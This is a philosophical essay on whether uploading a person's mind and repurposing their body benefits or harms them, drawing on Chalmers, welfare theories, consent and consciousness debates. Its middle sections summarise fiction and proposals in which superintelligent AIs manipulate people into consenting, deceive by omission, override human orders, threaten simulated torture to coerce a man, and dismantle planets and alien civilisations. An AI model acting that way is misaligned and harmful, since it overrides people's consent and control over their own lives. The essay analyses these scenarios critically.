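# Would Being Converted into a Computer Simulation Benefit or Harm the Person Converted?

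## What would conversion do, and what would count as a benefit or a harm?

Conversion is a hypothetical procedure in which a powerful agent, usually a superintelligent AI, scans a person, runs their mind on a computer with its memories intact, and turns their body or surroundings into computing hardware. The idea appears in science fiction, in forum arguments about what an advanced AI might do with humanity, and at the edge of academic philosophy, where it connects old puzzles about consciousness and personal identity with the question of what makes a life go well. No one can currently do this to a human or even a mouse. People argue about it because it looks like mass killing or a rescue, depending on one's assumptions.

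Conversion has two parts, moving minds onto computers and repurposing matter, and either can happen without the other. The *converting agent*, whoever carries out the conversion, could upload everyone who asked and leave the Earth as it was, or take the Earth apart for hardware and upload nobody. The *original* is the biological person before conversion, or the one who remains after a scan. The *upload* is the mind that runs on the computer afterwards.

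### Forms of uploading

Mind uploading means transferring or copying a person's mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processing. This definition deliberately leaves open whether the mind is transferred or copied, because people who agree about every physical detail of the procedure still disagree about that.

The usual taxonomy comes from *Mind Uploading*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2014). Uploading can be gradual, with artificial parts replacing the brain over time; instant, with the upload activated immediately after a scan; or delayed, with a gap between scan and activation. It can also destroy the brain (destructive uploading), preserve it (nondestructive uploading), or work from records of the person (reconstructive uploading).

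Chalmers describes a method of destructive uploading called serial sectioning. Technicians freeze the brain and analyse it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant components lie and how they connect. They then load this information into a computer model that also includes an accurate account of how neurons behave. According to Chalmers, many people think serial sectioning may be the first form of uploading to become feasible.

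Gradual uploading would use tiny devices, perhaps robots, inside the living brain. Each device attaches to a single neuron and learns to imitate its behaviour and how it connects to other neurons. When the imitation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place, perhaps leaving the cell's receptors and effectors where they are and sending the processing by radio to a computer outside. It then moves on to another neuron, and the process continues until every neuron has been replaced. The person could stay awake throughout. By the end, the outside computer may be doing all the processing.

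A nondestructive version might use the same devices to study the brain without replacing any of it. A more attractive method would be to scan the brain from outside the head, as functional MRI does, but in enough detail to record the activity of individual neurons and synapses. Chalmers saw no such technology coming soon. Reconstruction requires the least access to a brain and the most intelligence. A superintelligent AI would work backwards from old brain scans, genetic material, video, a person's writings and the testimony of people who knew them, and build something close to the original mind. A converting agent could in principle use this method to convert people who died before the agent existed.

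The labels overlap, since gradual uploading also destroys the biological brain. And if the agent wants to use the person's own body for hardware, even a nondestructive scan only delays the body's destruction. Suppose the agent scans a woman called Maya on Monday without hurting her, starts her upload that afternoon, and takes her body apart on Friday. For four days, two people remember being Maya. A destructive scan on Monday would have spared the original four days of thinking about the end of her biological life. Whether the two procedures differ in any deeper way depends on whether the upload is Maya, and philosophers disagree about that.

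### What the computer has to reproduce

A program that merely acts like Maya would not be an upload of Maya. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by running the same internal causal process at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely generate a false one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

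The difference is easy to miss from outside. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring map of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, but they call the result biologically meaningless because they learned nothing from it about worms or flies. Similarly, if an AI let a family chat with their supposedly converted uncle, and he got all his usual jokes right, that would not show that the AI had uploaded him.

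(The phrase "turned into a simulation" is confusing for this reason. It covers both the mind and the world the mind lives in. The mind has to be an emulation. The world around it can be as rough as a stage set.)

Scientists are very far from being able to do this with people. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete wiring maps at the level of synapses exist only for small animals, and that the largest comparable map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, in which people had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 identified cells. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system and described it as the largest brain map so far. By then, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, a startup called Eon Systems had claimed a full emulation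 of a fruit fly's brain driving a virtual body. But *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), a review of the simulated flies then circulating online, states that "we have not uploaded flies", because a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells.

None of this counts against the thought experiments, which grant the converting agent whatever technology it needs. But they still face the open problem that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation must include. Current models mostly omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits behave. An agent that guessed wrong about such details might keep Maya's memories intact and still produce someone with a noticeably different temperament.

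### Computronium

Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT proposed it in 1991 as a programmable material that could model almost any real object. Margolus's *Crystalline Computation* (1998), quoted in Leitl (1998), describes large crystalline arrays of identical computing elements, each of which can run backwards as well as forwards. Using identical elements would make the array easier to design, build and test, and the program rather than the hardware would handle any irregularity in a task. Margolus thought that a small chunk with molecule-sized elements would outperform all the computers then in the world combined.

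One of the uses he had in mind was calculating fluid flow. The word has since come to mean the best possible computer that a given amount of matter could make. An agent that wants as much computation as it can get would have a reason to turn anything made of matter into such a computer, including the tens of kilograms of atoms in a human body.

The agent may want the hardware in order to run the uploads, or may want it for something else and run the uploads as a concession. In the second case, because the agent controls the hardware, the length and quality of an upload's life depend on how much of it the agent continues to set aside for uploads.

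### Benefit and harm

To say whether conversion is good for Maya one needs something to compare it with. The comparative account of harm supplies this: an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and benefits them if it leaves them better off. For conversion,

$$\text{benefit} = V(\text{life with conversion}) - V(\text{life without it}),$$

where *V* is how good a life is for the person who lives it. A positive result is a benefit and a negative one is a harm. The years Maya has already lived appear on both sides and cancel, so only the future matters. The effects on her children, or on the rest of the world, don't enter into it except through their effect on her.

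Here is an example, with the assumption that Maya certainly survives as the upload. Without conversion she would live another 40 years, each worth 5 units to her, for a total of 200. With conversion she gets 300 years in a simulated world that she finds a bit thin, worth 2 units each, for a total of 600. The benefit is 600 − 200 = 400. Every one of her simulated years is worse than any of the years she gave up, and conversion is still good for her, because there are so many of them. (The years are years as she experiences them. A fast computer might get through them in an afternoon.)

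Suppose the agent reclaims the hardware after 50 of those years. Maya's life with conversion is then worth 100, compared with 200 without it. The difference is 100 − 200 = −100, so the agent has harmed her, even though her life was worth living to the end. But if Maya was terminally ill and would have died that same evening, the comparison is 100 against roughly 0, and the same 50 years in the same simulated world are a benefit. Much of the disagreement over conversion is therefore about the alternative, which becomes awkward when the converting agent also decides what the alternative will be.

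Adding up years like this is convenient, but the comparative account requires only that the two futures can be ranked. Someone who thinks that no number of thin years could make up for 40 full ones can therefore keep the account and use different totals.

The assumption about survival affects the result much more. If the upload is a new person who merely remembers being Maya, the 600 units go to somebody else. Maya's own future after conversion is worth 0, so she has lost 200, even if the upload is happy and sincerely thanks the agent.

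### What the units measure

The arithmetic doesn't show what makes a year worth 5 rather than 2. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in sorting the answers into three groups.

- **Hedonism** holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Only experiences count, so two lives that feel the same from the inside are equally good for the people who live them.
- **Preference satisfaction** holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are fulfilled. What matters is that the thing the person wants really happens, whether or not they ever learn of it, and critics object that people can want things that do them no good.
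- **Objective-list theories** hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. The lists differ from one philosopher to the next, and most of them include pleasure as one item.

In an ordinary life, pleasure, fulfilled preferences and objective goods such as friendship tend to go together, since people mostly want friends and mostly enjoy having them. Conversion can separate them. Suppose Maya's simulated world contains a copy of her brother that has no mind, which the agent runs so that she won't be lonely. She never finds out. On a hedonist view, this does her no harm. On a preference view, it does if she wanted her actual brother, because that preference has gone unfulfilled every day for 300 years. On an objective list view that includes friendship, she lacks a real friendship with her brother,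 and her contentment doesn't make up for it. The same simulated year can therefore score 5 on one theory and 2 on another, even when there is no disagreement about what happens in it.

### Good for the person, and permissible

Whether an act benefits someone is a separate question from whether anyone may do it to them. Suppose a surgeon gives blood to an unconscious patient, knowing that she has refused transfusions in writing, and she recovers and has 30 good years that she would not otherwise have had. By the comparative account the surgeon has very probably benefited her, but most people would still say that he wronged her. A living kidney donor, by contrast, takes on some risk and may well end up slightly worse off, but the surgeon who removes the kidney does nothing wrong, because the donor gave valid consent. Valid consent is agreement that is informed, competent and free enough to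 make an otherwise wrongful act permissible.

Conversion can make a person better off against her wishes, or worse off with her consent. An agent could upload Maya in her sleep, against her known wishes, into a life far better than the one she had. Or Maya could knowingly accept a poorer life as an upload so that the agent can use the freed matter to keep other people alive.

The preference theory narrows this gap between welfare and permission, since on that theory ignoring someone's refusal is already bad for them, but it doesn't close it. Maya's wish not to be converted is only one of the preferences that determine her welfare, and satisfying enough of the others could outweigh it, yet most people treat her refusal as something closer to a veto when deciding whether converting her is permissible. Strict utilitarians would reject the veto, but the two questions remain separate for them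 too, because they judge permissibility by the welfare of everyone affected, not just Maya's.

The title question therefore breaks into several smaller ones. Chalmers says the key self-interested question about uploading is "will I survive?", which he divides into whether the upload is conscious and whether it is the original person. If the upload is not conscious, arguably nothing can go well or badly for it, and Maya loses whatever her remaining life was worth. If it is conscious but is someone else, that person may flourish, but Maya is dead, at least in the ordinary sense. If it is conscious and is Maya, whether she benefits depends on how her life as an upload compares with the life she would otherwise have had. Chalmers leaves the moral issues aside, but even favourable answers to all these questions would not settle whether the agent was permitted to convert her.

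## What happens in the stories and proposals?

Whether Maya should want to be converted depends a good deal on who converts her and under what rules. Two works of fiction, a forum dialogue and an academic proposal each set out such rules in some detail. In all four, a superintelligent AI does the converting, and its goal or rules are meant to serve people. None of them covers an AI that is indifferent to people and just wants their atoms.

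### CelestAI and the consent rule

"Friendship is Optimal" (2012) is a story that a writer using the name Iceman published on FIMFiction, a site for *My Little Pony* fan fiction. In the launch announcement, Iceman said the story was about an optimizer written to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies". An optimizer here is a system that searches for the actions that would most increase some quantity, and then takes them.

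According to TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopaedia of plot devices, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game set in Equestria, the ponies' country. Hanna, an AI expert who runs the studio, builds an AI to operate the game, models it on the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia, and gives it the one goal that Iceman describes. Readers usually call it CelestAI. Hanna believes she has little time, because an AI she made for an earlier game showed signs of wanting to take over the world before her team shut it down, and other people are building worse ones. CelestAI destroys a depressed programmer's AI just as it is about to release a plague that would fix every human face in something like a smile. There are hints that Hanna mostly foresees what her own AI will do and chooses it as the best outcome available.

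CelestAI invents uploading because it can satisfy people's values far better inside the game than outside it. The procedure destroys the body. CelestAI may not upload people without their agreement or coerce them into it, but its programming defines both agreement and coercion loosely. A person only has to say the right words, and doesn't have to be informed, sober or of sound mind. Arranging someone's life so that they end up agreeing doesn't count as coercion. CelestAI rarely lies outright, because people would stop trusting it, but it leaves a lot out.

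CelestAI persuades people to upload by whatever means will work on each of them. Many of the first to upload are terminally ill. A girl called Rachel runs away from an abusive mother and becomes a pegasus filly. David, a lonely student, has a romance with a pony in the game, and CelestAI uses his lack of success with women to persuade him. Lars goes along with the uploading business for the money, but his fortune loses its value as the people who might have sold him things upload. CelestAI gets him to one of its centres, where a single virtual beer makes him drunk, apparently because CelestAI has put a large dose of alcohol into his blood. It then talks him into uploading.

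As people leave essential jobs they never liked, the outside world gets worse for those who remain. On the comparative account, this lowers the value of life without conversion, so each later arrival gains more from uploading than the one before, even if the simulated life has not improved.

### What CelestAI changes

Everyone who uploads becomes a pony, and the procedure also makes some changes to the mind. New arrivals can move their bodies as if they'd had them for years, know the right social gestures, and find ponies physically attractive. CelestAI also adjusts the world, partly so that it has to adjust people less. For example, ponies are vegetarian, but some plants taste of meat.

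Further changes need the person's spoken or written consent. Lars has a miserable first month as a pony called Hoppy Times, then asks CelestAI to make him enjoy it. Afterwards he complains that CelestAI could have arranged for him to want the change sooner. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it arranged the request that counted as his consent.

By most ordinary measures, the uploads then live very well. They have perfect health, and a pony that "dies" wakes up in hospital after some pain. They can still suffer mentally, though CelestAI tries to limit this. It will also remove boredom or increase intelligence and memory where this would satisfy the person's values. Each person gets a region of Equestria, called a shard, designed around their tastes. David's has about 20 mares for every stallion. The other inhabitants are mostly minds CelestAI created to suit him, including his girlfriend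 Butterscotch. After he uploads, she receives her own neural network and a slightly revised past. According to Iceman, CelestAI values created ponies as much as humans.

CelestAI also awards points in proportion to how well an experience satisfies someone's values. David compares two of his awards and wonders whether an intellectual epiphany really made him four times happier than a particularly good round of sex. The story thus assumes something like the units of welfare in the Maya example, though David isn't sure what they measure.

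Uploads cannot return to a human body. A few ask to die, and CelestAI lets them if it is convinced that death would satisfy their values. Equestria continues for hundreds of millions of years, and most people do not tire of it.

Almost everyone emigrates, and within a few decades the last man on Earth dies, still refusing to emigrate. CelestAI then takes the planet apart for computronium, killing all remaining life on it, and goes on to the rest of the Milky Way and other galaxies. Its goal covers only what its programming counts as human, which seems to mean anything with a brain sufficiently similar to a human's. It counts one six-limbed species in a distant galaxy as human and persuades its members to upload, but it doesn't count other intelligent species and uses them as raw material.

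Iceman has not claimed that the story is a forecast. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) argues that no AI built by then looked like CelestAI, since none was trying to maximise a formal goal. The story is more useful as an example of an AI relentlessly pursuing people's values as it understands them.

### Prime Intellect, which doesn't ask

Roger Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it online in 2002. In it, a computer scientist called Lawrence builds a series of thinking machines. In the second chapter, he watches proudly as one of them, Intellect 39, argues with visitors who don't believe computers can think. Its successor, Prime Intellect, obeys the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. A robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless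 that conflicts with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

Prime Intellect stumbles on a quirk of quantum physics that lets it rearrange matter and energy at will. According to TV Tropes' *Literature / The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the AI soon throws humanity into a "Lotus-Eater Machine", a pleasant artificial world that people cannot easily leave, so that nobody can come to harm. Asking first would have made little difference, because the Three Laws rank protection from harm above obedience, which is the Second Law. An AI that regards ordinary mortal life as harmful therefore has to rescue people even if they order it not to. Williams, in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, refers to a "Second Law lock-out" and attributes it to Lawrence having worked before anyone had defined the kind of goal system that might prevent it.

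One of those rescued is Caroline, who was dying of cancer. She resents the immortal life Prime Intellect gives her, in which she can have anything except the sense that her life means something.

Like Maya in the version where she is terminally ill, Caroline should benefit from even a fairly thin existence. Yet in Williams's story, she is the one who complains. If lasting pleasure is all that counts, her complaint matters only to the extent that it spoils her mood. If meaning is one of the things that make a life good, endless years without it might be worth much less than they seem. She would have a grievance even if her new life were excellent, because no one gave her a choice.

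She keeps her resentment, which she might have lost in Equestria. CelestAI would have treated it as a problem to solve and would probably have got her to ask for the solution.

### A law-abiding AI wants B's atoms

The forum dialogue began as a reply to people who couldn't see what was wrong with CelestAI. Its author wanted an AI that would look even safer. The AI in the dialogue never lies, even to be kind, obeys explicit commands, and can't touch anyone in the physical world without explicit permission. A man called B has signed up for a simulated paradise.

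When the AI mentions that uploading will destroy his brain, B hesitates. He isn't sure he can trust the AI, or that the upload will be entirely him. So the AI scans him nondestructively and comes back a week later to show him, on a screen, that his upload is enjoying itself enormously. B is pleased and a little envious. The AI then says that it will kill "the instance" it is talking to and use the atoms to improve the simulation.

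B objects that he wants to live. The AI replies that the resources he would use in an ordinary lifespan could give his upload eons of happiness, that the earlier B freely agreed to be uploaded, and that the upload also wants the atoms and is begging for them on the screen. B says the AI can't touch him without his permission, and the AI agrees. It then lets slip that B's neighbour John has killed his wife Mary to provide for their uploads. It adds that this wasn't technically a crime, since no jury would have found John guilty given his mental state.

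B orders the AI to stop trying to persuade him. It obeys, and asks whether it may make a prediction instead. It says that another AI came into being inside the simulation a second before B gave the order. If B agrees to give up his body, that other AI has not created a place where copies of him can be hurt; otherwise, it has. The first AI insists that this is consistent with maximising *expected* human happiness. It expects B to give in, because all his copies did.

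The dialogue contains no figures, but the reasoning can be put in a formula. Let *G* be the welfare the AI gains if B gives up his atoms, *T* the suffering it would have to inflict if he refused and it carried out the threat, and *p* the probability that he gives in. If making the threat costs nothing in itself, the AI expects to come out ahead when

$$p \times G > (1-p) \times T.$$

Suppose B has 40 years left at 5 units a year, a total of 200, and the same resources would run his upload for 10,000 years at 5 units a year, a total of 50,000. Then *G* is 49,800. If there are even odds that B will give in, the threat is worthwhile only if *T* is below 49,800. If the AI is 99% sure he will give in, it can threaten up to about 4.9 million units of suffering. So the more predictable B is, the worse the threats a maximiser of this kind can justify, and an AI with a scan of his brain can predict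 him very well.

The author traces the problem to B's conflicting preferences. The B who signed up wanted paradise, the B in the room wants to stay alive, and the upload wants the hardware. An AI that counts all three, and finds that the upload takes by far the fewest resources to satisfy, will side with the upload while still obeying every command literally. Some readers accept this result and say they wouldn't want to go on living outside after a successful upload, because that would waste resources. Others deny that uploading benefits the person in the room, who still has every problem he had before the scan. These readers disagree about what the original left behind has reason to care about, and a kinder AI wouldn't settle that disagreement.

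### A universe for each person

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposes something like conversion as a way for an AI to serve everyone when their values can't be combined. Suppose one person wants a silent valley and her neighbour wants a city in it. An AI that serves both must overrule one of them or give each a compromise. Yampolskiy proposes that it instead give each of them a separate world, which he calls an individual simulated universe. *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2019) summarises the idea by saying that a superintelligent AI would create a personalised simulation for every human mind, and that people would also be happier and stay happy for longer.

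The neighbours' dispute goes away if each would be content with a simulated valley or city. The AI still has to work out what each person values, and some values concern other real people. If Maya wants her actual brother's company and he wants to be left alone, putting them in separate universes gives him what he wants but her a substitute.

The proposal doesn't require conversion either. Ziesche and Yampolskiy discuss both uploads and virtual worlds that a biological mind would enter through ever-improving devices. Someone living that way would keep their brain unless the AI interfered with it.

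Ziesche and Yampolskiy themselves worry about the other characters in these universes. People are unlikely to stay happy for long without company, so the simulations need other characters, and characters good enough to be company might be able to suffer. Some of the underlying programs might suffer too. A resident could hurt these characters on purpose, or by accident because their minds are so unfamiliar. The characters could also suffer without human involvement, for instance from boredom. Ziesche and Yampolskiy concede that this is speculative, but if it's right, the suffering in a universe could outweigh the bliss of the person it was made for.

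As a partial remedy, Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose giving each transferred human a new sense that registers the suffering of the characters they deal with. The person ought to stop whatever is causing the suffering, and the system could take control if they don't. In the earlier arithmetic, effects on others counted towards a person's welfare only if they also affected that person. The new sense would deliberately create such an effect by making residents perceive pain they would never have noticed, which may help the characters but make the residents' own experience less pleasant. Ziesche and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the policy would still not address a resident who enjoys watching characters hurt each other, and that it would not help the programs underneath.

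### The rules side by side

| | CelestAI | Prime Intellect | B's AI | Individual simulated universes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent asked | Yes, but it need not be informed or sober | No | Yes for the upload; then the AI seeks B's agreement to his death | Ziesche and Yampolskiy set no rule |
| Original destroyed | Yes, in uploading | Nobody stays outside | Not by the scan; the AI wants the body afterwards | Not necessarily |
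| Mind altered | Yes: some changes on arrival, others on request | Caroline, at least, keeps her discontent | No change mentioned | A compulsory sense of others' suffering, under the proposed policy |
| Exit possible | Only by death, if CelestAI is convinced it would satisfy the person's values | Not by dying, since everyone is immortal | Not discussed for the upload | Ziesche and Yampolskiy set no rule |
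| Fate of those who refuse | Persuasion until they agree or die, in a collapsing society | No chance to refuse | The AI threatens to have their copies hurt | Ziesche and Yampolskiy set no rule |

The blanks in the last column matter a great deal. Individual universes would be an offer if people could leave them and anyone who declined had a decent world to live in outside. If everyone has to go and nobody can leave, the proposal comes close to what Prime Intellect does to Caroline, though each universe would be better suited to the person in it.

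### Is CelestAI a utopia?

Readers of "Friendship is Optimal" disagree about whether it ends in a utopia or a catastrophe. TV Tropes contributors note that some readers had to be told the story is meant to be cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment.

Readers who approve of the outcome usually compare it with an alternative. One, in the discussion of the B dialogue, would choose CelestAI's world over the present one because it sacrifices comparatively little of what they value, though they grant that better worlds are possible. Another calls CelestAI a relatively good outcome and doubts that the most likely outcome of building advanced AI is as good. A post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on the forum for the science-fiction setting Eldraeverse, similarly describes humanity as lucky. Most people in the story continue as minds recognisably descended from their earlier selves, with their values satisfied,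 and few of those who experiment with building godlike AIs could expect to do so well. The post also includes reservations, and the superintelligence in the Eldraeverse would offer friendship and ponies only under stricter rules on consent.

All these verdicts depend on the assumption that people survive being uploaded. Fans who reject it regard the story as an account of billions of deaths. According to one entry on TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of disturbing afterthoughts, every uploaded person is dead and Equestria contains only digital copies who don't realise what they are, perhaps because CelestAI has altered their minds to stop them looking into it too deeply. Some sequel writers respond to this concern by having CelestAI transfer the brain one neuron at a time while the person stays conscious, though unable to form memories of it.

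Other entries on the same page would still apply even if everyone survived uploading. CelestAI never stops asking, so a person who doesn't want to upload can give in, commit suicide, or spend the rest of their life making sure they never say yes in a moment of anger. It lets one man die rather than give him medical help. Uploaded people can't be sure that what they hear about the outside world is true. Hanna very much wants not to have made a terrible mistake, and CelestAI can make sure she doesn't feel she has.

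CelestAI also destroys an unknown number of alien civilisations, whose members were never going to be uploaded. It doesn't judge the values it satisfies, so for an uploaded serial killer it could create ponies who are perfect victims, including some who enjoy it. These are good grounds for calling the ending a catastrophe, but they have almost no bearing on whether uploading was good for David.

The two camps are therefore often judging different things, and changing one detail of the story would change some readers' minds but not others'. If CelestAI moved people neuron by neuron, a reader who thinks the uploads are only copies of people who died might accept the process, but one who objects to what happens to the aliens would not. If the universe had no aliens, that second objection would disappear, but CelestAI would still have persuaded Lars to upload while he was drunk. Readers who call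 CelestAI a relatively good outcome would lose most of their case if Hanna had had time to build something better, or if no rival AI had been close to finishing its plague, even though life in Equestria would be just as pleasant.

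## Would the upload be conscious?

The uploads in Equestria might not experience anything. This is bleaker than the view that they are only copies of dead people, because readers who hold that view usually assume that the copies are enjoying themselves. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to have a headache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a kettle. An upload might talk about headaches exactly as Maya did without experiencing anything.

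This question comes before the others because the value of Maya's simulated years depends on it. The total of 600 units in the earlier example was based on the assumption that someone experienced those 300 years. If nobody did, a hedonist has to put the total at zero. Other theories of welfare might put it slightly higher. If Maya wanted her novel finished, an unconscious program could finish it, and on the preference theory that might count in her favour, but so might a friend finishing it after her death. If the upload were not conscious, destructive conversion would be a death, and at best it would leave her family with a convincing replacement.

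It would be hard to tell whether an upload was conscious. As Chalmers points out, we don't appear to be able to work out from a complete physical description of a mouse what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything, and we have no instrument that detects consciousness. Functionalists hold that a system is conscious because of how its parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Biological theorists hold that only living things, or only things with brains, can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He concedes that nobody has any idea how silicon could give rise to consciousness, but nobody has any idea how neurons do either.

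### Replacing neurons one at a time

That reply only puts silicon and neurons on an equal footing. Chalmers goes further by arguing from gradual uploading, a procedure philosophers also use to argue about the separate question of identity. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives the fullest version of the argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

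The argument relies on the idea of functional organization. To specify a system's functional organization, one lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules that take the system from one moment to the next. For part *i*, the rule has the form

$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_1(t), \dots, s_n(t), \text{input}(t)\big),$$

where *s* is the state of a part, and similar rules give the system's outputs. The material of the parts doesn't appear anywhere. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share these rules, and are in matching states, at a level of detail fine enough to fix everything they are disposed to do. For brains, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough.

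Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that a silicon isomorph of Chalmers, called Robot, feels nothing. Chalmers is at a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd roar and has a throbbing headache. Chips replace his neurons one at a time, each chip following the same rule *f* as the neuron it replaces. The series begins with Chalmers, who is conscious, and ends with Robot, so consciousness must disappear along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

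If consciousness disappears suddenly as chips replace neurons, then replacing a single neuron eliminates an entire field of vivid experience. Switching between that neuron and its chip would turn the experience on and off. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, because any particular cut-off would be arbitrary and no known fundamental law contains such a jump. One could also replace the crucial neuron in smaller pieces, and if experience still disappeared suddenly, its presence would depend on a few molecules.

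If experience disappears gradually, there is someone halfway between Chalmers and Robot, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Where Chalmers sees bright red, hears a roar and has a headache, Joe sees washed-out pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. But Joe's organization is the same as Chalmers's, so he still raves about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He is sincere and reasons well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and can't find out. In ordinary cases of fading experience, functioning changes too. For example, people dropping off to sleep don't go on describing themselves as wide awake. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that a rational, conscious being could be as badly wrong as Joe. He concludes that experience doesn't fade, so Joe sees bright red and Robot is conscious.

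A companion argument is about what kind of experience Robot has. If Robot saw blue where Chalmers sees red, two systems somewhere in the series would differ in no more than a tenth of their parts and still have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines installing the parts that differ in his head as a backup circuit with a switch. Each flip would change his experience of the apple on his desk from red to blue or back, and he would notice nothing while looking straight at it.

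He concludes that consciousness is an *organizational invariant*, a property that two systems must share if they share their causal organization. Being a computer is such a property, so a simulated computer is a computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm is not wet because wetness depends on more than causal organization. If consciousness is an organizational invariant, a good enough simulation of Maya's brain would be conscious and have the same sort of experiences she had. The principle applies to the finished system, however it was made, so an upload made from frozen slices would be conscious if one made neuron by neuron would be.

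All of this assumes that a perfect functional duplicate is possible. If neurons do something that no computer can calculate, no chip will follow the same rule. Chalmers replies that he claims only that a system with the same organization has the same experience, so systems that lack that organization don't count against his principle. This is a fair defence of the principle, but Maya's upload may be one of those systems, in which case the principle wouldn't show that it has her experience.

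### Could experience fade unnoticed?

John Searle, a philosopher who thought consciousness depended on the brain's biology, accepted that it might fade. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle imagines a patient slowly going blind as silicon replaces parts of his brain. The patient wants to shout that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. On this version, Joe knows what is happening to him but can't say so, rather than being mistaken about his experience.

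Chalmers answers that nothing in Joe's head could constitute this knowledge. Joe's amazement would have to correspond to something in his brain, but his remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway. Presumably the chips aren't producing the horrified thoughts either. This seems right unless beliefs can be independent of everything physical, which Searle did not want to say.

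A more recent defence of fading has the same problem. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that consciousness is fundamental and that a living body is what an individual mind looks like from the outside. The body has to be autopoietic, meaning that it continually produces the parts that produce it, and computers don't do that. They grant that a chip could perfectly copy a neuron's function. But they say each replacement removes part of the living subject, whose thoughts may come to feel "mechanized" or "foreign" until only a speaking automaton is left. They therefore deny Chalmers's premise that experience and cognition can't diverge so greatly.

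But if someone starts to find their thoughts foreign, what they think has changed, and the chips were supposed to leave that alone. Bekkers and Ciaunica also say that if a subject behaved and reported exactly as before after full replacement, this would count as evidence against their view. Yet reports are behaviour, and they accept that the finished machine would behave flawlessly. Their view is therefore bound to fail the test unless the chips change the reports, in which case the chips aren't functional duplicates.

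They also cite people with artificial limbs, one of whom described "fitting a dead thing to your live body". This is evidence that replacing body parts can feel strange, but a prosthetic arm doesn't send the nervous system the signals that the old arm did, and its owner, unlike Joe, can say that it feels strange.

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) gives a better reply. It compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, bit by bit, keeping the shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, the experience of the basketball game might just be a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. If so, as the chips go in, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that what has the pattern is a brain.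 It is then indeterminate whether Joe is having the original vivid experience, and he is definitely not having a faded one or any other. So there is no conscious person who is wrong about what he feels, and no single neuron whose replacement clearly ends Joe's consciousness.

This reply requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen reasonably answers that evolution went from single cells to people in tiny steps, and that a sharp boundary between unconscious and conscious life somewhere along the way also seems incredible. The reply also requires experience to belong to the whole pattern rather than to separate parts. Otherwise, replacing only the neurons that handle vision could produce someone who is blind, fully conscious in other respects, and unaware of being blind.

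I think the replacement argument is weaker than it looks, though Mogensen gives no reason to think Robot *is* unconscious. When the bronze in the statue of Aristotle is slowly replaced with gold, it stops being a bronze but is still a statue. Functionalists think being conscious is like being a statue, while biological theorists think it is like being a bronze. Gradual replacement doesn't show which view is right.

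### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

Other biological theorists dispute Chalmers's starting assumption that some chip could follow the neuron's rule. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) disputes that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A computer's program can be separated from the machine that runs it, but in a brain, according to a passage by Seth quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, there is "no sharp separation between 'mindware' and 'wetware'", because activity at every scale is tangled up with chemistry and metabolism. Alex O'Connor's interview with Seth, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, mentions neurons that interact specifically with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism.

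A functionalist can agree to simulate metabolism if it affects what neurons do. The converting agent would then need a more detailed scan and a bigger computer. Seth's view has more force if consciousness requires real metabolism, but then he needs to say what real metabolism contributes beyond its effects on the rest of the system. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

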